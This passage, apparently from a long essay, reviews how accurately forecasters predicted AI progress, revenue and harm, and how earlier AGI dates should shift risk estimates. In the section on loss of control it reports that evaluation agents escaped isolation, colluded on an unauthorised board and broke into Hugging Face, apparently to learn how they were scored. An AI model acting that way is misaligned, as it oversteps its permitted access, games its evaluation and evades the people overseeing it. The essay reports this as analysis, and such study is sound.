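Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On the four benchmarks other than OSWorld, an average of 80% of these ranges contained the result, though only 70% did on Cybench. OSWorld is excluded because Epoch AI later corrected its result, and the figure for the ranges may predate the correction. Fewer than half of the respondents gave usable ranges, and the average covers only four questions. Still, this group's ranges for benchmarks did not need to be much wider.

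### OpenAI's ratings of its own models

Four more questions were about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which describes how the company tracks catastrophic risks from its models. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI rated each area of risk as low, medium, high or critical. Respondents estimated the probability that each rating would rise during 2025.

| Risk area | Change in rating | Median probability | Outcome |
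|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Autonomy (such as improving itself or avoiding shutdown) | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None, because OpenAI dropped the category |

If the first three questions were independent, the median probabilities would imply about a 12% chance of three rises. That is only mild evidence of underprediction, and the questions are surely related.

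The weapons forecast was the clearest miss. OpenAI's "high" rating required a model either to help an expert develop a new kind of threat or to help someone with basic training in a relevant field create a known kind. Many respondents argued that truly new threats would be too difficult, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they did not expect a model to help people with basic training, and Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 seems to have met that standard. The experts who were surprised by the virology test had made a similar mistake.

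A company's rating of its own model depends on company policy as well as its judgment of what the model could do. OpenAI wrote the thresholds, decided whether its models had crossed them, and could change the rules, as it did in April 2025 when it removed persuasion from the framework. A company might raise a rating because it can't rule out a danger, or be slow to raise one because it is worried about its reputation. Some respondents expected OpenAI to be slow to raise its ratings.

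A rating can rise even if nobody is harmed. OpenAI strengthened its precautions in 2025, so its models could have become more capable without putting the public in more danger.

The weapons question therefore gives some support to the timing argument, because a company recognised a dangerous capability sooner than even a worried group had thought likely. It does not help us judge whether the group underestimated harm, because AI Digest did not ask about any actual attack or accident.

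### Revenue and public concern

Respondents made their largest error on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

An outdated starting figure explains part of the gap. AI Digest told respondents that total revenue was $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but by December it was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4 over the year, and it actually grew by a factor of about 4.8. Even with the correct starting figure, the growth forecast would have given about $22 billion, more than $8 billion too low.

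Forecasters with excellent records also underestimated revenue. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, finished third in the survey but had predicted about $17 billion. She writes there that she was too optimistic about nearly every benchmark and much too pessimistic about revenue, which is the opposite of what people usually say about AI forecasts.

Respondents also overestimated public alarm. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. About 0.6% did, up from about 0.4% a year earlier.

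Revenue is an imperfect measure of what AI can do, but customers rarely pay this much for a system that only does well on tests. The result is evidence that AI's practical use kept up with expectations as its benchmark scores improved.

### Short and long timelines

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well on the benchmark questions as those who expected them later, so accuracy on these questions is not a good way to choose between their views of AI's future. The first group's mean score was −0.014 and the second's was +0.059, where higher is better. The difference is tiny compared with the range of individual scores, which ran from about −6 to 2, and it is far from statistically significant.

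The two groups made different predictions. For example, people with short timelines expected higher scores on FrontierMath. But some benchmark results were above the median forecasts and others were below, so neither high nor low forecasts were consistently more accurate.

Epoch AI also points out that people can have long timelines without expecting slow progress on benchmarks. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, has argued that human-level AI is decades away. Eli Lifland, who took part in the 2021 contest, expects it much sooner. Much of their disagreement is about how much progress a high benchmark score represents towards AI that can replace human workers, so both could predict next year's scores perfectly and still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive.

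The comparison also covers a narrow range of views. Because 90% of respondents expected human-level machines by 2040, most of the "long" timelines would count as short elsewhere, so the survey can't show how accurate a real sceptic would have been. And it compares respondents by their timelines, so it doesn't show whether those who gave lower *risk* estimates were less accurate.

### What a time horizon measures

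Forecasts from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey of experts and superforecasters, were less accurate. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the forecast for 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* treats this as a substantial underestimate, though one reader replied that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five and earlier models had together solved three.

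In April and May 2026, LEAP asked about a measure that depends less on any single set of questions. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed rating AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length means the time a skilled person needs. METR, where most of them worked, times professionals on software tasks and then has an AI system attempt each task several times. It fits a curve for the probability of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

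$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here *h* is the "50% time horizon", the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time, and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, the length at which the AI succeeds 80% of the time, is *h* divided by 4<sup>1/*β*</sup>. If *β* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

A three-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take human professionals, and the AI usually finishes them much faster. An AI with this horizon cannot necessarily do every three-hour job. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the tested tasks are self-contained, mostly involve programming, and have results that a computer can score. The professionals are also new to each task, so they take longer than someone who already knows the project.

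### LEAP's forecasts for 2026

When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). This result already exceeded the public's forecast, and it represented more than four fifths of the rise that the experts expected by the end of the year.

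The experts' number is close to what a simple extrapolation would have given. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time of the 50% horizon at about 210 days over the long run and about 135 days during 2025. The 80% horizon has followed a very similar trend. Starting from 1.5 hours on 20 April, the long-run rate gives 3.5 hours by the end of December, and the 2025 rate gives 5.6. The median panellist seems to have allowed for growth but not for the recent acceleration.

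Their longer-range forecasts were even more cautious. The median expert expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Even at the slower, long-run rate, the horizon would have reached eight hours in September 2027. If it were 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and eight hours at the end of 2030, it would double only about once every three years. The panel may have had good reasons to expect such a slowdown, but the trend up to then showed no sign of one.

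By September, METR had added no newer model to that chart, so its highest 80% value was still 3 hours and 6 minutes. The tasks had become too easy, and METR warned that 50% horizons above 16 hours were unreliable because it had few tasks of that length. On 20 November, it published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that growth was still exponential on tasks with checkable answers. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

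The exact number of hours is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that differences between the people METR timed could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, though the doubling time hardly changes. On that estimate, a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes could really be anything from about 1.3 to 7 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The LEAP panellists were predicting METR's published number, so these problems don't excuse their forecasts, but they do limit what anyone can conclude from the miss.

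Real work is harder than METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that forecasts based on time horizons greatly overestimate what AI can do at work, and that the gap is widening. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of an employee. But the share of tasks completed in OpenAI's estimate had doubled since March. Naam's evidence is therefore a good reason to doubt that time horizons show how much work AI can do now, but a weaker reason to think that practical ability is growing slowly.

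### How LEAP's panel changed its mind

LEAP also repeated a question it had first asked nine months earlier, about AI's impact by 2040. Panellists used a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

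Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. The superforecasters had started further from the experts' view and closed about half the gap. Their median date for AGI, 2047, was now slightly earlier than the experts' 2050, among those who assumed it would arrive this century. (LEAP's definition requires AI to outperform nine in ten professionals at almost all non-physical work, at a reasonable cost.)

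These changes are modest given that, over the same nine months, AI won olympiad gold and the time horizons METR measures grew several times longer. About three quarters of the panellists changed their forecast by no more than one point, and 11% lowered it by more than one point.

A larger impact from AI is not necessarily more harmful. In the same survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. Someone who accepts that they underestimated AI can conclude that its benefits will be larger than they thought.

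### One forecaster's year

Cotra published her forecasts for 2026 on 14 January, when the longest 50% time horizon was just under five hours. Her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, so she had deliberately allowed for some acceleration.

In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Ajeya Cotra wrote that she now expected more than 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it. She worked at METR and had adjusted her previous forecast for earlier underpredictions, but it still looked too low within about six weeks.

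She had also made ten predictions about what AI would achieve in 2026, giving five tasks about an 80% chance and the other five about 20%. Planned Obsolescence (2026) reviewed them in August. AI had finished a Pokémon game with little special help and solved the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad, where several systems got perfect scores. It could probably make a simple story-based computer game. She had thought AI unlikely to write a paper fit for a leading mathematics journal, but considered that prediction beaten "in spirit" because AI had settled more than a dozen open questions, even if it might still explain them badly. AI was far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests, and it was unclear whether it could manage a child's birthday party.

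Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but the number of tasks achieved was less striking. Her probabilities implied that AI would achieve about five of the ten tasks by the end of the year, or about three by mid-August if successes came at a steady rate. By mid-August, AI had achieved two, three or four, depending on how one treats the doubtful cases. It was far ahead of her forecasts in mathematics but roughly on schedule in logistics and video.

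She did not think this required her to raise her estimates of more extreme events. In January she had given a 10% chance that AI could almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year, and a 0.5% chance of an unrecoverable loss of control over AI. She explained that her milestones were easily specified tasks, which AI is disproportionately good at. Several people whose views she respected had also told her in January that her probabilities were too high. Soon after the Opus 4.6 result, months before the August review, she had written that 10% seemed about right again, so the surprising result seems mostly to have kept her from lowering her estimate.

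In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate (range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI itself caused most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called this "very unexpected" in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, even though they were among the most bullish forecasters in the field. The most bullish of them had previously given even odds that AI would surpass the best human AI researchers before 2029. All of them now thought this would probably happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

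Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. A year earlier, Greenblatt had instead overestimated progress. He had seen fairly compelling arguments that the 50% time horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of about two and a quarter hours.

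## Predictions of progress and harm that came too early

Greenblatt expected too much of GPT-5, and other forecasters have also overestimated AI. Any assessment of whether AI forecasts have been too low overall must include the ones that were too high.

### The broadest sample

The broadest such count comes from Open Philanthropy (2023). In 2019 it commissioned 111 questions about AI progress on Metaculus, and 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023. The questions covered benchmark scores, computing power, the number of new papers on machine learning topics, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies.

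For each question, the analysis calculated where the true answer fell in the Metaculus forecast, as a percentile running from slow progress to fast. If forecasters are unbiased, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100. Across all 69 questions, a statistical test found no sign of bias.

But the even spread hid errors in opposite directions. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers. They also overestimated the economic indicators, but by a small enough margin that it could be due to chance.

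The benchmark questions are the most relevant to risk, because they are directly about what AI can do. The overestimates are weaker evidence that people expect too much of AI. Some of the computing questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations, not AI. The biggest misses on computing probably happened because pandemic shortages and demand from cryptocurrency miners pushed up the price of graphics chips. The number of papers that appear in any six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines.

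Respondents to the 2025 survey underestimated AI companies' revenue more than anything else, which fits badly with one possibility considered in the analysis, that AI does surprisingly well on tests while its practical effects lag behind. Most of the analysis's 69 questions closed before ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out or very soon afterwards, so they provide little evidence about the years when AI improved fastest.

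When the Metaculus forecasts were too high, they were often much too high. If forecasts are well calibrated, about one in five of the results that fall below the median should also fall below the 10th percentile. In this sample, more than half did. Forecasters' ranges were therefore too narrow at the low end as well, which supports the uncertainty argument.

Older samples don't show that forecasters generally underpredicted AI progress either. Open Philanthropy cites a 2021 review of 64 AI questions that found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Its own check of 34 questions from an earlier Metaculus series found no bias.

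The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, publishes about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. When a prediction that something will happen within a year is wrong, it is usually because the event did not happen in time. However, this format can hardly reveal underprediction, because the grades leave out breakthroughs that the report did not predict.

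### Hinton and the radiologists

The best-known premature prediction about AI came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. His reason, quoted in The New Republic, was that it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, although he added that "it might be 10 years". Ten years later, the United States had about 10% more active radiologists but still too few, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*.

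The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's forecast that AI would take over the reading of scans from his advice to stop training radiologists, though people often retell the remarks as a prediction that the profession would disappear. The forecast was partly right. El Espectador's *La IA no sustituirá a los radiólogos, pero cambiará drásticamente su trabajo* reports that American regulators had authorised about 1,400 medical devices with AI by early 2026, three quarters of them for radiology, and that some tools read certain images as well as specialists or better. But Gans notes that most radiology models look for a single finding in a single type of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them in a day's work.

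The advice failed mostly for reasons that had little to do with AI's abilities. Diagnosis takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time. American public health insurance pays for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. Cheaper and faster scans also led doctors to order more of them, and radiologists' caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

Hinton now accepts much of this. In a June 2026 interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), he says he based his idea of the profession on one former student, who disliked dealing with people and spent his days interpreting scans. According to Business Today's *AI job losses or new opportunities?* (2026), he still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually but calls his original date "way early".

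Forecasts of catastrophe can go wrong in the same way, because they also infer what will happen in the world from what AI can do. That inference depends on facts about hospitals, laboratories or armies that an AI expert may not know. Gans and his co-authors, who had studied what radiologists do, predicted in a book that several jobs in medical imaging would still need people.

The comparison is limited, though, because the licensing rules, insurers and payment systems that protected radiologists' jobs would not stop a terrorist or an out-of-control AI system. Other obstacles would stand in the way of a catastrophe, such as the practical difficulties that most novices in Active Site's trial failed to overcome.

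### Driverless cars

Companies have been even more optimistic about driverless cars. In January 2016 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, predicted that within about two years an owner in Los Angeles would be able to summon a car from New York, as Al-Sibai recounts in *This 2016 Elon Musk Prediction About the Future Turned Out to Be*. In 2019 he promised driverless taxis for the following year, and he repeated the promise in 2020. Tesla began a trial in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with only 10 or 12 cars (Fortune, 2025).

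Other companies made similar mistakes. TechYes lists General Motors' plan to mass-produce cars without steering wheels by 2019 and a 2016 claim by the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft that most of its rides would be in driverless cars within five years. In November 2026, Lyft's finance chief said driverless taxis would still take "a long time" to reach a meaningful scale (Sriram, *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end*).

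These people were selling cars, rides or shares, so the dates they predicted may reflect what they wanted investors to believe more than what they expected. The Metaculus forecasts are better evidence of how well people predict AI when they have a reason to be accurate.

Still, driving shows why high benchmark scores may not lead quickly to practical use. Getting nine out of ten questions right is an impressive score, but a car that crashed on one trip in ten would be too dangerous to use. Some dangerous uses of AI require more reliability than others. A hacker who can try a hundred times may need to succeed only once, while someone building a virus has to get every essential step right.

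A technology that arrives later than promised can still spread quickly. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports that Waymo provided about 50,000 paid driverless rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 in 2026. Someone who had concluded from the broken promises that driverless taxis would never work would have underpredicted this growth.

### AI 2027

Some of the most detailed predictions come from people who expect AI to become extremely dangerous soon. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. In one of its two endings, AI kills all humans by mid-2030. The group thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later because they gave some probability to much longer delays.

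Several of them work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation that has since compared the scenario with events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) includes these results:

| Milestone | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
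| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Overall, the project estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario allows roughly 21 months from its publication to the start of 2027, when coding is fully automated, and 33 months to the end of that year. At 65% of the pace, these periods become

$$\frac{21}{0.65} \approx 32 \text{ months} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{33}{0.65} \approx 51 \text{ months},$$

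so the same events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The project expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, which moved the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The project arrived at 65% by giving each category of prediction equal weight, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. A simple average of the predictions gives 75%. Progress on METR's time horizons was slightly faster than in one version of the project's model, but only two thirds as fast as in the graph the project had originally published, which contained an error.

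The group's expectations had meanwhile moved later. In January 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2027, and in August it was the end of 2029, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reports that a revised forecast put superintelligence in 2034.

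The forecasts then began to move earlier. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved the median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, judged progress to be at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. In November, Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report on Anthropic that AI progress there was about 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate, which put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. Under even their most aggressive model from less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

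The same forecasters expected too much progress in 2025 and, if METR is right, too little in 2026. Forecast ranges that were too narrow would explain both errors, while consistent optimism or caution would not.

The November estimate is much less certain than a benchmark score. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report, and that OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar measure. Naam argues that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents could complete reliably grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* implied. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with Lifland and colleagues that dates should move earlier, but thinks AI able to take over AI research is less than 50% likely to arrive in 2027. The scenario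 could therefore still prove too early.

### Warnings about fake text and elections

People have also predicted harm that did not come when expected. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, but withheld the full model for fear that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. When it published the full model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

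OpenAI had given no probability or date for the misuse it feared, though critics remember its warning as a false alarm. It had also described the decision as an experiment in how to publish AI research responsibly. Some of the misuse did appear later, with better models. In October 2024, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 20 deceptive operations that year, though it had no evidence that its models had helped them build large audiences.

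The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the next two years, partly because AI had made it easier to produce and billions of people were about to vote. After the 2024 elections, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases of political content made with AI. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and judged that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta, which owns Facebook, said that AI-generated content made up less than 1% of the misinformation about politics and social issues that its fact-checkers identified around major elections that year.

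These two findings make it unlikely that AI transformed the elections, though neither measures how many votes AI changed, and fact-checkers can spot a fake video more easily than ordinary machine-written text. The newsletter Second Thoughts quotes an *AI 2027* forecaster as acknowledging that "AI propaganda hasn't been as effective as feared".

People who worried about propaganda were right that AI would soon write fluent, persuasive text, but they overestimated its effects, much as Hinton overestimated AI's effect on radiology. False stories were already cheap to produce, so lowering the cost further did not necessarily help them reach or convince more people.

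*AI 2027* may also have been too optimistic about harm. It predicted that by late 2025 ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. But in July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". The AI Futures Project lists this as a possible counterexample, since users had prompted some of the behaviour but not all of it.

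### Deaths, damage and loss of control

Forecasts of deaths, large financial losses or loss of control over AI would be a better test of risk estimates, but the main forecasting projects have produced almost no resolved questions about these outcomes. Open Philanthropy's sample and the 2025 survey contain none. The XPT's questions about AI catastrophes and the biosecurity studies' questions about epidemics are all for 2028 or later.

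The most serious incident of 2026 therefore has no obvious forecast to compare it with. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored.

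Mother Jones cites the attack as an example of AI systems putting high scores ahead of their designers' wishes. It is therefore relevant to loss of control, and it happened outside a simulation. But unless someone recorded a probability for such an event in advance, nobody can tell whether forecasters underestimated it. A forecasting question about mass deaths would not have counted it. Questions about smaller events, such as an AI system breaking into another company's computers without permission, would resolve more often and could show whether forecasters expect too much or too little trouble.

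Some recent warnings do have dates. Mother Jones quotes Christiano, now on OpenAI's board, as saying in November 2026 that there was "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that killed very large numbers of people, or of an overthrow of the government. Mowshowitz reports that Lifland said he was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Mother Jones adds that even most people who worry about extreme risks think those risks are more likely to be years away than months.

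If nothing of the kind happens by May 2027, many people will probably say that Christiano was wrong. How much a quiet six months should count against him depends on what he meant by "reasonable". Suppose he meant 10% and a sceptic would have said 1%. As with extinction forecasts of the same size, a single quiet period would favour the sceptic by only 1.1 to 1. If people made ten independent warnings of this kind and none came true, the evidence would favour the sceptic by

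$$\left(\frac{0.99}{0.90}\right)^{10} \approx 2.6 \text{ to } 1.$$

Failed warnings can therefore add up to meaningful evidence, but only if people state them as probabilities and keep count of them all.

Some predictions will be impossible to score because they depend on what people do. For example, if companies or governments deliberately slow AI development, the late arrival of what Lifland and colleagues forecast for 2027 will not show that their forecast was wrong.

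### How selection distorts the record

People remember surprises more easily than accurate forecasts, so each side can pick the errors that suit it. Someone who argues that progress is always faster than expected can cite the 2022 MATH result and leave out both the robustness result from the same contest and the XPT's overestimate of carbon capture, while someone who argues that AI is overhyped can cite predictions by Hinton and Musk. Hardly anyone cites the 2025 forecast for FrontierMath, which was less than a point from the result.

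The choice of questions also matters. Researchers usually create benchmarks that current AI systems do badly on, because a test that every model passes can't distinguish between them. Scores therefore have much more room to rise than to fall. Companies also try to raise the scores that people watch. Epoch AI notes that many laboratories optimise their models for SWE-bench Verified and that some people's job is to improve the score. A forecaster who treats a benchmark as a neutral sample of what AI can do will tend to underpredict the score, and may then overestimate how well a high-scoring model will do other work.

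Naam points out that benchmarks also tend to use problems that are more clearly defined than those in ordinary work. Underpredictions of benchmark scores are therefore weaker evidence about AI's ability to organise a business or carry out an attack.

Forecasters can overcorrect for these effects. Some respondents to the 2025 survey reasoned that companies would work especially hard on SWE-bench Verified, and that scores usually rise quickly once a model starts doing well. The median forecast for that benchmark was 7 points too high.

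Warnings about harm are also hard to judge afterward, because people act on them. Suppose that releasing a model carries a 20% risk of a serious attack without safeguards and a 2% risk with them. The company adds the safeguards, and no attack happens. Someone who thinks the risk was 2% with or without safeguards will regard the warning as a false alarm. But on both views, the chance of no attack was 98% once the safeguards were added, so the outcome isn't evidence for either view over the other.

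Anyone whose warning fails can say that precautions prevented the harm, so the claim needs independent support, such as a case where the precautions were missing or removed. GPT-2 is one of the few such cases. OpenAI lifted its restriction after nine months and no great wave of misuse followed, which suggests that the model had posed little danger from the start. No comparable test exists for the biological safeguards that AI companies strengthened in 2025, because the companies have kept them in place.

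## How much an earlier arrival date changes a risk estimate

According to the timing argument, risk estimates should rise if AGI looks likely to arrive sooner than people had assumed. How much they should rise depends on how likely people already thought AGI was, and on whether an early arrival would be more dangerous than a late one.

As before, the risk by some date is *pc*, where *p* is the probability that AGI arrives by then and *c* is the conditional risk. Now suppose faster progress persuades someone to raise *p* to *p*′ but tells them nothing new about *c*. Their risk estimate changes by a factor of

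$$\frac{p'c}{pc} = \frac{p'}{p} \le \frac{1}{p},$$

because no probability can exceed 1. Someone who already gave AGI an 80% chance can raise their estimate by at most a quarter, however fast AI improves. Someone who gave it a 5% chance could multiply theirs by up to 20.

### Dates and risks in the 2022 tournament

The XPT also asked participants to estimate the probability that Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI existed. Hadshar reports the median answers in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* Dividing the tournament's median extinction probabilities by these medians gives a rough estimate of the risk conditional on AGI. The last column shows the largest factor by which certainty about AGI could multiply each group's risk estimate.

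| Date | Group | Chance of AGI | Implied conditional risk of extinction | Largest possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.01% | 100 times |
| 2030 | AI experts | 9% | 0.22% | 11 times |
| 2050 | Superforecasters | 20.5% | 0.15% | 4.9 times |
| 2050 | AI experts | 46% | 2.4% | 2.2 times |
| 2100 | Superforecasters | 74.8% | 0.51% | 1.3 times |
| 2100 | AI experts | 87% | 3.4% | 1.1 times |

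If the superforecasters had been certain that AGI would arrive by 2100, their estimate of extinction risk by that year would have risen from 0.38% to only about 0.51%, roughly a sixth of the AI experts' 3%. The experts thought AGI was 1.2 times as likely to arrive by then and almost seven times as likely to cause extinction if it did. If the superforecasters had adopted the experts' dates and changed nothing else, their estimate would have been 0.44%. On these numbers, expecting AGI too late explains very little of their low estimate.

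Dividing the median extinction risk by the median chance of AGI only approximates the median risk conditional on AGI. Only five AI experts and between 27 and 32 superforecasters answered the AGI question, while 29 AI experts and 88 superforecasters answered the extinction question. Even when the same people answer both, dividing the medians can mislead. For example, three forecasters might give AGI a 100%, 50% and 10% chance, with conditional risks of 0.2%, 2% and 5%. Their overall risk estimates would be 0.2%, 1% and 0.5%. The median risk divided by the median chance of AGI would then be 1%, but the median conditional risk would be 2%.

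An earlier arrival date raises a risk estimate much more when the deadline is near, because *p* is usually small then. If someone's probability of AGI by 2035 goes from 10% to 50%, their estimate of the risk by then becomes five times as high. The biosecurity experts' increase from 0.3% to 1.5% is an example, since their question was about 2028 and most of them hadn't expected AI to reach the relevant capability until the 2030s.

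A risk estimate can rise by a large multiple and still be small, however. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2030 at one in a million, so even a hundredfold increase would raise it only to one in 10,000. Their median AGI date in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey was 2047, which implies roughly a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 if it arrives this century at all. The old estimate of 0.03% for extinction by 2050 should then rise to about 0.07%. The two surveys had different participants and defined AGI differently, so this calculation shows only the rough size of the change.

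### A stricter definition of AGI

In a follow-up survey after the tournament, the institute also asked XPT participants directly how AGI would affect the risk. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters who answered had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. Their median was 1% on the assumption that AGI arrived by 2070. The AI experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6% under the same assumption.

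The superforecasters' estimate more than quadrupled, although the maximum rise in the table is a factor of 1.3. The main reason for the discrepancy is that the follow-up survey defined AGI more strictly, as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or a transformation of society on a similar scale. Superforecasters gave this only a 13% chance by 2070, and AI experts 20%. With those probabilities, the superforecasters' estimate could rise by a factor of at most 7.7 and the experts' by at most 5. The actual rises, by factors of 4.4 and 3, were well below these limits.

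How much an earlier arrival date can raise a risk estimate depends on how capable AI must be before it becomes dangerous. People can be nearly sure that something called AGI will exist this century and still doubt that it will replace all human labour by 2070. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that AI could pass one widely used set of tests for AGI and still be unable to do most remote jobs. If only the more capable kind of AI is dangerous, faster progress could raise risk estimates much more, because the arrival of that kind is less certain.

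However, the wording of the follow-up question may have exaggerated the rise. As Hadshar describes it, the question asked for the probability of human extinction if AGI arrived, without specifying AI as the cause. In the tournament itself, the Forecasting Research Institute found median estimates for extinction from *all* causes of 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts across all fields, the same figures the two groups gave in the follow-up. Some respondents may have counted nuclear war and pandemics too, in which case part of the apparent effect of AGI comes from the change in wording.

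Respondents to the survey also estimated the risk of extinction by 2200 if AGI arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 1% by 2100 to 3% by 2200, while the experts' rose only from 6% to 7%. If AGI arrived in 2050 and then carried a constant extinction risk of 0.02% a year, the total risk would be about 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, matching the superforecasters' medians. They seem to have treated AGI as a state risk, which builds up over time, while the experts expected most of the danger soon after it arrived, as with a step risk.

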